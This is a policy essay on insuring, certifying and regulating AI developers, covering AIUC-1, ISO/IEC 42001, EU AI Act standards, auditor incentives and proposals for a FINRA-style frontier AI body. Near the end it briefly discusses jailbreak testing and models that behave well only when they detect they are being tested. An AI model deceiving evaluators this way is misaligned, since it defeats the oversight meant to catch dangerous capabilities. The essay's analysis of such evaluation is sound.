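The startup AIUC is trying to build such a market for AI agents. In an interview with Fortune (2025), its founder, Rune Kvist, compared the company to earlier insurers that tested electrical appliances and crash-tested cars. AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, has 50 requirements and borrows from credit ratings and SOC 2, a common audit of software companies' security, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026).

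LRQA, an audit firm that works with AIUC, describes a process that combines a review of a company's policies and technical safeguards with thousands of simulated attacks on its agents every quarter. Repeated tests can catch a company that weakens its safeguards after approval, which a single app store review cannot. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the voice company ElevenLabs obtained the first policy after its agents went through more than 5,000 simulations. The policy covers data leaks and financial losses from the agents' false statements. Since June 2026, companies with the AIUC-1 certificate can also display it in the Cloud Security Alliance's public security registry (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026).

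The comparison with credit ratings is only partly reassuring, because bond issuers shopped around for lenient ratings. An insurer has a stronger reason to be strict if it pays when an approved agent fails. But AIUC relies on established insurers to back its policies, and the more of the losses they bear, the less AIUC loses by approving a careless customer.

### What a premium discount can buy

Suppose a company's AI customer service agent has a 5% chance each year of causing a $2 million loss, perhaps by promising refunds that the company must honour. The expected loss is $100,000 a year. The insurer adds $40,000 for its costs and profit and charges a premium of $140,000. A better filter would halve the chance of a loss and cost $30,000 a year. If the insurer cuts the premium to $90,000, the company saves $20,000 a year by installing the filter.

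The same method fails for a catastrophe. Suppose a frontier model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, and an insurer sells the developer $5 billion of cover:

| | Customer service agent | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of the loss | 5% | 0.1% |
| Damage | $2 million | $1 trillion |
| Most the insurer would pay | $2 million | $5 billion |
| Expected payout per year | $100,000 | $5 million |
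| Discount for halving the chance | $50,000 | $2.5 million |
| Expected damage prevented per year | $50,000 | $500 million |

A safeguard that cost $200 million a year would be well worth having, but the discount would cover barely 1% of the cost. The developer's savings from avoiding its own losses would not cover the rest. If the developer could pay at most $100 billion before going bankrupt, halving the risk would save it an expected $50 million a year.

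The insurer would also struggle to set the right price. If it insured 1,000 customer service agents, it would expect about 50 claims a year without the filter and 25 with it, enough to see that the filter works. If it insured ten frontier developers for ten years, it would have a 90% chance of seeing no catastrophe if each developer's yearly risk were 0.1%, and an 82% chance if the risk were twice as high, so a clean record would barely help it distinguish the two. The insurers in Kvist's historical examples had more claims to learn from because fires and car crashes were common.

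Even small losses become hard to insure if they happen together. The 1,000 agents would normally produce about $100 million in claims a year, against $140 million in premiums. If they all ran on one model, with a 5% chance each year of a fault that made every agent fail, claims would still average $100 million a year, but the insurer would pay nothing in most years and $2 billion in a bad one. Shared models make broad exclusions attractive to insurers even when each customer is careful.

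Insurers can hire people who know how to attack a model, and AIUC-1 includes tests for jailbreaks, which are also relevant to severe misuse. But the number of tests is better suited to ordinary losses than to severe misuse. If an agent resisted all 5,000 simulated attacks, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.06%, or 600 successful attacks per million attempts. A company can absorb 600 bad refunds, but even one successful request for help with a weapon might be too many. A policy that covers only false statements and leaked data also gives the insurer no financial reason to look for failures involving weapons.

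Nuclear utilities had to convince their insurer that someone was inspecting their plants. But a frontier developer can go uninsured if it finds an insurer's safety conditions too strict, unless its investors, its customers or the law require insurance.

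## Technical standards and certification

Like insurance, a technical standard constrains a company only when someone else insists on it, usually a customer, a government or a court.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

A newspaper that licenses Larkfoto, the imaginary photo app, for its picture desk can require in the contract that Larkfoto hold a certificate under a named standard. If Larkfoto loses the certificate, the newspaper can end the contract and perhaps claim damages. A government can put the same condition in a tender, where it applies to every bidder. Bidders often pass it on to their suppliers.

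Courts can also give weight to a standard. In a negligence case, a judge asks whether a company took reasonable care, and can compare its conduct with a published standard. Following common practice is not a complete defence, though. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, and the court did not accept the excuse that few other owners supplied radios.

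EU law goes furthest in giving technical standards legal effect. Since 1985, much EU product legislation has set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards, according to a European Commission reply to the European Ombudsman. A *harmonised standard* is one that a recognised European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it receive a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities must treat their products as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A company may comply in another way, but it must then show that its method meets those requirements.

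### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

In December 2023 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. A company that adopts it must assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM hold certificates, according to the think tank CEPA. The Amazon, Google and Microsoft certificates cover parts of their AI operations.

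Private certifiers carry out the audits. An auditor normally reads the company's policies first, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether the company follows those policies. The company lists which of the standard's 38 controls it applies and justifies any it leaves out. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter check each year.

At Larkfoto, the auditor would ask for the list of risks, who is responsible for each, and the record of complaints. The owners decide how much risk to accept. They could record the risk that users will undress people in photographs, rate it as moderate, promise a monthly review of complaints and produce the minutes. An alert auditor might object that this response is too weak, but the standard does not require the auditor to upload a photograph and ask the app to undress someone. AIUC-1, the insurance-linked standard for AI agents,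 does include simulated attacks.

Certification gives corporate customers evidence that an outsider has examined how a developer manages AI, but CEPA notes that it does not guarantee that ChatGPT answers accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude. This evidence has some value, because a developer with a named person in charge of incidents will probably respond faster than one without. But when competing developers all hold the certificate, customers can't use it to judge whose model is safer. In the chemical industry, outside certification of management systems had no discernible effect on emissions or accidents.

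The quality of the certifiers is a separate problem. ISO and the IEC published requirements for certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, only in 2025. Britain's accreditation service recognised its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001, the British Standards Institution, in January 2026, more than two years after that standard appeared.

### The late European standards

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, for standards to support the EU's AI Act. The request covers ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The organisations' joint AI committee, JTC 21, has more than 1,000 experts and is their largest technical committee, according to Hennessy and Mügge's *European standardization in flux*. By November 2025, the committee had published or begun 40 standards, 31 of them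 intended as harmonised standards.

The committee missed two deadlines, and the EU postponed the rules that depended on its work. Most of the dates below come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. Parliament's position dates from 16 June and the Council's decision from 29 June, according to the amending law (Council of the EU, 2026).

| Date | Event |
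|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission requests standards for high-risk AI |
| April 2025 | Committee misses the first deadline |
| August 2025 | Committee misses the extended deadline |
| June 2026 | Parliament and Council postpone the high-risk rules |
| October 2026 | First harmonised standard takes effect |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules begin for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring (originally August 2026) |
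| 2 August 2028 | Rules begin for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (originally August 2027) |

The first standard, EN 18286, sets out how a provider of AI systems should manage quality (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, nearly three and a half years after the Commission's request. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it is mainly about process. A company that follows it is presumed to meet the Act's duty to have a quality management system, but still has to show separately that its product is accurate and secure.

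Other standards are some way behind. CEN-CENELEC's draft on risk management, *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. Its cybersecurity draft, *prEN 18282*, reached the same stage that month, eight months late, and is listed for publication in January 2027. The draft on logging, the automatic recording of what a system does, was 15 months late, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* lists publication for 30 May 2027. The Commission took about three months to review and cite EN 18286. If it takes as long with the logging standard, companies will have about three months to apply it before the December deadline. They will have no time if the schedule slips again by as much as it already has.

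A harmonised standard can also determine who checks the product. Providers of most high-risk systems may assess their own products. Langenbucher explains that providers of certain biometric systems, such as some that recognise faces, may do so only if a harmonised standard exists and they have fully applied it. Otherwise, they must hire an outside *notified body*, a certifier that a public authority has approved. Companies that help write such a standard therefore also influence whether anyone else will inspect their products before sale.

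None of this yet applies to the frontier models that pose the most severe risks. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. It points developers to a code of practice instead, but following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

### Who writes the rules

National standards bodies choose the experts on JTC 21, who include academics, campaigners and many employees of large technology companies. In early 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that of 143 committee members it analysed, 55% represented companies or consultancies, 16% came from academia and 9% from civil society. These figures are only a rough guide, because the group has a cause to promote and its sample was a small part of a committee of more than 1,000.

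Better figures on the experts' affiliations are hard to get. When the group asked the Commission for the affiliations, it answered that it held no documents showing them. Hennessy and Mügge interviewed ten people involved in AI standards and policy, who would speak freely only off the record. A consultant on the committee may also be working for a client the other members don't know about.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman. The group wanted the European Commission to publish experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants name their clients. In the letter opening the inquiry, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman asked how the Commission supervises the development of EU standards for AI. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudsman asked the Commission for greater transparency (European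 Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The cost of taking part keeps many people away even where the rules admit them. If an expert spends 40 days a year on one working group's drafts and meetings, at €600 a day, that costs €24,000. Following all five of the committee's groups would cost €120,000, before travel and membership fees. A company that expects to sell high-risk systems across Europe can treat this as a minor expense, but a small charity would have to give up other work.

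The EU pays for some public-interest groups to take part. One of them, the consumer organisation ANEC, worked on EN 18286 from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. National standards bodies cast the votes, however, so these groups have to persuade them. The committee works by consensus, which prevents companies from outvoting everyone else but also lets a determined minority delay or weaken a text.

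### Companies that define their own compliance

Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that companies are already setting the standards by which others will judge them. A law requires "human oversight" or "accuracy" without specifying how much. The official standard is late, so each company decides for itself what the term means and documents its decision. When someone sues, that document may be the only detailed account of what compliance requires, and the court may rely on it.

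The article finds the same pattern in American employment law. Congress banned hiring practices that produce unjustified racial or sexual disparities but did not say how to measure those disparities. In 1978 federal agencies supplied a measure in their guidelines for aptitude tests. Under their rule of thumb, a test is suspect if one group's pass rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's. No agency has written an equivalent for AI hiring tools, so the companies running those tools choose their own measures.

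Just Security names no court that has adopted an AI company's documents as the legal test, so the last step of the argument is still a prediction. Postponing the AI Act also gives the committee time to finish before most of the high-risk rules apply. If it does, companies will no longer each decide for themselves what the law requires, and their influence will depend on what they can persuade the committee to accept.

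The usual argument for involving companies in standard-setting is that they have the expertise. Hennessy and Mügge note that standard-setters can supply technical knowledge that lawmakers lack and can update a standard more easily than a parliament can amend a law. Yoo favours flexible standards that companies, users and others write together and that differ between industries. They would cover performance, data disclosure, validation methods, protection against attacks, and acceptable risk, which Yoo would judge against what happens without AI rather than against zero risk. Writing useful rules on most of these subjects requires people who have built and tested such systems.

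Acceptable risk is different, because expertise alone cannot settle it. Suppose an agency uses AI to screen a million benefit claims, of which 10,000 are fraudulent:

| Setting | Frauds caught | Honest claimants flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8,000 | 19,800 |
| Cautious | 5,000 | 4,950 |

Engineers can measure these numbers, but whether catching 3,000 more frauds justifies accusing 14,850 more honest people is a political judgement, and a supplier that advertises its fraud detection has an interest in the answer. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families after using a risk-scoring algorithm, and Just Security points out that no published standard existed for an acceptable error rate.

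The Commission provides some counterweight. Seven of its officials are registered as observers on JTC 21, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. Hennessy and Mügge found that the EU was exceptionally involved in this committee, especially on fundamental rights. The Commission can also refuse to cite a finished standard. But it says it may not interfere with technical content if a standard meets the legal requirements, even though technical content such as an acceptable error rate is also political.

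For frontier models, the expertise is even more concentrated. The people who know how to test whether a model can attack a computer network work mostly for the developers, a few specialist evaluators and government institutes. A standards committee that excluded the developers would probably write poor tests. The committee could instead let developers propose how to measure a danger and have people who don't sell the model set the pass mark.

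### The Gujarat experiment

Even a well-written standard achieves little if auditors report what their clients want. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this in Gujarat, India, where plants with a high potential to pollute had to submit yearly audits by auditors they chose and paid themselves.

The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants, and randomly chose 233 of them for a new system that lasted two years:

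- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid auditors a fixed fee, so a plant could not reward a favourable report.
- Independent technical staff revisited some plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The other 240 plants kept the old system, under which auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. For particles in the air, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it was not. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' character.

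Plants in the new system also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk of action by the regulator once it received accurate reports.

The experiment introduced the changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements or the bonus. It also depended on a regulator with the power to punish plants. An AI auditor who reports honestly to a customer or an insurer may have less effect, because either can ignore the report.

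Repeat checks could work for some AI audits. If an auditor reports that a model resisted 98% of a fixed set of attacks, a second team can run the same attacks on the same version. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor's opinion that a company manages its risks adequately is much harder to check this way. Randomly assigning auditors is also harder with frontier developers, since few firms have the skills to audit them and some of those may already work for a competitor. Paying auditors from a central pool is easier to arrange. Nuclear utilities already fund their shared inspectorate according to how many reactors they own, and AI developers could contribute according to how much computing power they use.

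### Langenbucher's proposals for AI auditors

Langenbucher divides the people who check AI companies' compliance into three groups:

| Group | Example | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established firms | Large audit and law firms | A reputation to lose | May also sell consulting to the client |
| Specialist newcomers | Start-ups that test for bias | Technical knowledge | Little reputation and almost no public oversight |
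| Publicly accredited bodies | Notified bodies under the AI Act | Approval and monitoring by a public authority | Certify one product against specific rules |

Coffee and Partnoy proposed strict liability for financial gatekeepers. Langenbucher opposes extending it to AI auditors, partly because the rules on AI are unsettled. Accountants largely agree on what a "material" error is, but AI researchers and lawyers still dispute what "fairness" and "explainability" mean. An auditor might learn only in court which definition was right. Insurance would be expensive, and cautious auditors would recommend more precautions than the risk justified.

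Auditors also have too little information about the products they certify. A client may hire an auditor to check for bias and share only the data needed for that check, while the public takes the certificate as approval of the whole product. If the product then fails in some other way, strict liability would punish the auditor for a failure it could not have prevented.

These objections are strong when an auditor gives an opinion on a vague legal term, but weaker when it certifies a plain fact, such as having run a particular test on a particular version of a model. A legislature could impose strict liability for false statements about such facts and require proof of negligence for other statements.

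Negligence law is also an unreliable way to hold certifiers accountable, as a scandal over breast implants showed. The French manufacturer PIP filled implants with cheap industrial silicone while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland was approving its quality system. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the implants or read the company's business records. German courts then cleared TÜV Rheinland, but French courts held it liable for the same conduct. The EU has since required certifiers to make surprise visits to medical device manufacturers. An AI auditor who examines only the documents a developer chooses to supply could miss a similar deception.

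Langenbucher would rely more on disclosure, in two layers. Auditors would publish their general methods and testing standards. For each client, they would also issue a short certificate or score explaining what they tested without revealing the client's secrets. Readers could then see, for instance, that a certificate rested on interviews and paperwork and that nobody had tested the model. Langenbucher accepts that publication would let competitors copy an auditor's methods and might lock in immature tests. She still favors it because an auditor's failure is almost impossible to detect when its methods are secret.

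Disclosing methods would not have exposed the false readings in Gujarat, however, because auditors could have described a sound way to measure smoke and then recorded the wrong number. Catching that requires someone to repeat the measurement.

Langenbucher draws on the AI Act's rules for notified bodies to keep auditors independent. These bodies must not help design the systems they assess, offer consultancy that conflicts with their independent judgement, or depend on the provider or its competitors. Langenbucher would also give auditors a contact at the client other than the managers whose work they are checking, much as financial auditors report to an audit committee of independent directors. This is harder for AI because few independent directors can follow a technical audit.

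These rules remove some conflicts of interest but leave the main one that the Gujarat experiment removed. In most cases a provider can still choose its notified body, and it pays the one it chooses.

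## An industry-run regulator for frontier AI developers

American stockbrokers also pay for their own inspections but cannot choose the inspector. Nearly all must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that charges them fees, examines their records and can expel them from the business. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI developers.

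### How FINRA works

FINRA is a non-profit corporation formed in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. In 2024 it oversaw about 3,200 firms and more than 600,000 brokers.

Membership was voluntary when the NASD began in 1939, but members could deny outsiders the trade discounts they gave one another, so staying out was expensive. Later, brokers could choose direct supervision by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) instead, until Congress ended that option in 1983.

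A firm's fees depend mainly on its revenue, staff size and trading volume. FINRA examines each firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. If examiners find violations, FINRA can fine, suspend or expel the firm and ban individual brokers from the industry. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

The SEC inspects FINRA and must approve most of its rules before they take effect. Public governors must outnumber industry governors on FINRA's board. Some industry seats are reserved for small and medium-sized firms, so the largest firms cannot fill them all.

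A broker expelled from FINRA would lose nearly its whole business, because no other regulator can admit it. In the two-part model, that gives FINRA more power over brokers than an app store has over most apps.

### FINRA's record

FINRA does punish large firms. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, its largest fine ever, and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million for misleading information, service failures and other faults. Nobody can count the violations that such penalties deter, so FINRA's failures are better documented than its successes.

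One of the NASD's failures fits the definition of capture by the firms overseen. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers on Nasdaq, which the NASD owned, almost never used odd eighths of a dollar in their price quotes for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more. Someone who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them lost at least $250, when a gap of an eighth would have cost $125. In 1996 the SEC censured the NASD for failing to police the dealers, who had great influence over it. The NASD agreed to spend $100 million on better enforcement and to give people from outside the industry at least half of its board seats. The SEC corrected the NASD only after two outsiders had analysed public price data.

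FINRA also missed one of the largest frauds of its time, a scheme of about $7 billion that collapsed in 2009. Allen Stanford's brokerage, a FINRA member, sold certificates of deposit from Stanford's bank in Antigua. A review that FINRA commissioned found that its staff had received credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. Part of the problem was doubt over whether the certificates counted as securities, which FINRA regulates. Having a second regulator, the SEC, did not help, although it had received warnings too.

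Brokers with bad records often stay in the business. Using data from 2005 to 2015, the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that 7% of financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. About half lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another in the industry within a year. FINRA has since adopted a rule that lets it require firms with unusually bad records to set money aside for future claims.

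### Hassabis's proposal

Under Hassabis's proposal, published on 14 July 2026, developers would submit a new model for review up to 30 days before release. A US-led body would test it for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and become a condition of deployment in the United States once the process had proved effective, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Independent technical experts would sit on the board, the federal government would oversee it, and US national laboratories would help develop the tests. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, reports that the body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous.

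In the two-part model, changing review from voluntary to compulsory can reverse a developer's decision. Suppose a 30-day wait for review would cost a developer $300 million in sales, while skipping review would lose it $100 million in business from cautious customers. The developer would skip review. If the law then barred unreviewed models from the United States, where the developer earns $20 billion a year, it would wait. It could not hide a public release, but it could submit a weaker version than the one it sells, much as some app developers changed their apps after approval.

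Evaluators can do useful work in thirty days. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, notes that the independent evaluator METR spent a month in spring 2026 with unreleased models at four developers at once. Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch and found a jailbreak that worked on all kinds of requests. Both evaluations depended on the developers' consent.

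A review before release would still come too late if thieves stole a model while its developer was using it internally. A condition on US deployment would also do little to restrain a foreign developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download. FINRA has a simpler task because it licenses firms and can examine them at any time.

### From the G7 meeting to the December deadlines

| 2026 | Event |
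|---|---|
| June | President Trump orders officials to design a scheme for government access to models up to 30 days before release |
| 17 June | Hassabis calls for a US-led standards body at the G7 summit in France |
| 14 July | Hassabis publishes the full proposal |
| 17 July | Bloomberg reports a similar plan under review at the White House |
| 15 September | OpenAI says it is working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google |
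| 24 September | The Information reports that the three plan to proceed without government oversight |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a voluntary accord with Trump |
| 3 December | The six companies and the White House agree on dates for the accord |

The G7 leaders and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and other developers heard Hassabis's idea. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended adding civil society to the process and making the rules enforceable. Its precedent was the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. Countries that ignore those standards risk being blacklisted, which damages their access to financial markets.

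*US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reports that two weeks after the summit, the US government was already negotiating with developers over voluntary standards for releasing models. Developers had complained that the government's recent moves to slow new models, including the June directive on Anthropic's Fable 5, were ad hoc. Officials sped up their work after the release of a new Chinese model set off a fall in AI shares. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, and Trump had not yet seen it. Officials had not decided who would pay for the regulator, what the tests would cover or what the SEC would do. Microsoft's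 Satya Nadella, OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk praised Hassabis's version.

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against an industry standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). A draft executive order then stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to a lack of support inside the administration, while *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) attributes it to opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

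The companies responded by proposing the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which they hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, specify how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. 李 reports that the working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself, since a centre in the Commerce Department already does some of this testing. The companies have not set out any enforcement powers for SAFA, and no launch had been reported by early December.

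In a separate accord on 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, promised internal controls and independent audits. The accord has little legal force, as the headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* indicates. Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. He also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, as The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports.

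On 3 December the companies met Trump's AI task force and accepted deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. The White House said these controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have independent board committees review compliance by the same date.

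Contrary to what Trump said, none of these steps has one company inspect another. Each developer hires its own auditor, the same arrangement that produced false readings in Gujarat. Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. One advantage of the accord over SAFA is that Meta and Nvidia signed it.

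### Competing regulators and voluntary certificates

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes several private regulators instead of one. The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a ceiling on a certain kind of accident, and license regulators that can achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one. The regulators would compete on price and on the quality of their methods, and the government would revoke the licence of any that missed the required outcomes.

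Competition could produce better tests than a single body would, because a regulator with a cheap and accurate test would win customers. Competition could also reward leniency, as it did among credit rating agencies. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government's licence to prevent that, so the government has to measure outcomes well. This is feasible for frequent harms such as fraud by AI agents, but much harder for rare catastrophes, for the same reason that insurers would struggle to price them.

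Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify developers that opt in. In return, certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Under SB 813, a similar California bill from 2025, the state's attorney general would designate private certifiers. An early version of the bill gave certified developers a legal defence against some injury claims.

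Suppose a developer expects to pay $300 million a year in misuse claims. If certification costs $50 million and protects it from all of those claims, it will opt in. Now suppose a better filter would cost $100 million and prevent $200 million of the claims. Without certification, the developer would install the filter to save money. Once certified, it would save nothing by doing so and would install the filter only if the certifier required it. Legal protection therefore removes a reason to be careful, which makes the certifier's standards more important. A legislature could reduce the problem by capping damages instead of abolishing them, or by withdrawing protection from a developer that hid a known fault.

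| Design | Must developers take part? | Who chooses the reviewer? | Main penalty | Government's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's body | At first no, later yes | Nobody: there is only one | No US release | Oversees the body |
| SAFA | Undecided | Undecided | Not set out | None planned |
| September accord | No | The developer | None announced | Agrees dates with the companies |
| Competing regulators | Yes | The developer, from a licensed list | Depends on the regulator | Sets outcomes and licenses regulators |
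| Voluntary certificates | No | The developer, from an authorised list | Loss of legal protection | Authorises and oversees certifiers |

### Industry money

Hassabis expects most of the money to come from industry, because the body would need to pay for "world-class technical talent" and a great deal of computing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). This funding could give large members leverage over the body, especially while membership is voluntary. If the body spent $400 million a year and its largest member paid 40% of that, the member could threaten to withdraw $160 million after a bad review. FINRA's members cannot make this threat because leaving FINRA means leaving the business. Nuclear utilities have a similar arrangement with their shared inspectorate.

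Requiring developers to pay fees leaves open who writes the rules. In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, the first two of whom advised US agencies on AI, propose that money from outside the industry pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean. Developers would pay for shared testing equipment that any evaluator could use. They also warn of "composition drift" at FINRA, in which public governors acquire conflicts of interest over time, so a formal majority of public governors is not enough.

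Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, points to accounting. The body that writes international accounting standards began in 1973 as what Gadinis calls a club of the profession. In 2001 its members became full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and began drawing salaries from a separate foundation. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has had a veto over who sits on the board but no say in the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards.

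The accounting model is good for writing rules but less useful for enforcing them, because companies still choose and pay the auditors who apply the standards. After the Enron scandal, Congress moved the inspection of American auditors from their own profession to a new board under the SEC. An AI standard-setter based on this model would need a similar inspector. Gadinis reports that California registered its first AI inspectors in September 2026, but they had no agreed standard to inspect against.

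### The cartel charge

On 13 September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them and who can take part.

The concern is realistic, since the Nasdaq dealers kept prices high and their own association failed to stop them. A shared regulator gives competitors regular meetings and a respectable reason to agree on limits. The risk is clearest in the proposed power to coordinate a slowdown. Delaying a dangerous model protects the public, but an industry-wide slowdown also spares the leading developers the cost of racing one another. Competition law has tests for such agreements.

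The cost of review could exclude small developers even if nobody intends it to. If preparing a model for review costs $20 million, a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.04% of it, while one with $200 million would spend 10%. 李 reports that the first round of SAFA's assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, which would spare them this expense. But if large customers start to demand SAFA's approval, a developer outside it could lose business without having had a vote on the standards.

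Gomez's charge is stronger against a body that three competitors design in private than against regulation in general. Fees could rise with revenue, and a threshold based on what a model can do would exempt small developers whose models are not dangerous. Securities law requires FINRA to represent its members fairly and to avoid unnecessary burdens on competition, and the SEC can reject a rule that violates these requirements. SAFA would have no such supervisor under the September plan.

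### Secret findings and uncertain tests

While a FINRA examiner might find forged account statements, an AI examiner might find a new way to break into power companies, and publishing it would help attackers. The article for the Council on Foreign Relations warns that a body with early access to every frontier model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. If intelligence agencies took control of the body's findings, the public could no longer judge its work. If the body avoided sensitive subjects to keep control of them, the government might first learn of a dangerous capability from an adversary.

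A group under the National Security Agency designed the government's own framework for access before release, which *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) has already criticized as secretive. A partial solution is for the body to publish which model it tested, its general method and the result, but withhold the attack technique, because secrecy about the method would be harder to justify than secrecy about a working attack. Britain's institute, for example, published its finding that GPT-5.5 had a universal jailbreak.

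Scientists have not settled how to measure dangerous capabilities, and test scores are less certain than a pass mark suggests. Suppose the regulator blocks any model that completes at least half of 100 independent hacking tasks. A model that would complete 45% of such tasks in the long run has an 18% chance of being blocked, while a more dangerous one that would complete 55% has a 13% chance of passing. With 400 tasks, both errors fall to about 2%. More testing reduces these errors, but it does not show whether performance on laboratory hacking tasks predicts attacks on real networks.

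Deception is harder to measure because a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave well for that reason. The most deceptive model may then get the best score, and running more of the same tests will not expose it. Updates after approval are also a problem, as they are for app stores. A government agency would face these problems just as much. They are a reason for the body to report a range instead of just a pass, to test again after release, and to let outsiders challenge its methods.

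### The case from financial crises

In September 2026 the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, published an objection by Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, based on financial crises. The years before 2008 offer a close parallel to voluntary AI review. From 2004 the SEC supervised the five largest American investment banks under a voluntary programme. In 2008 Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch had to find buyers, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley put themselves under the central bank's supervision. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme that September and concluded that "voluntary regulation does not work".

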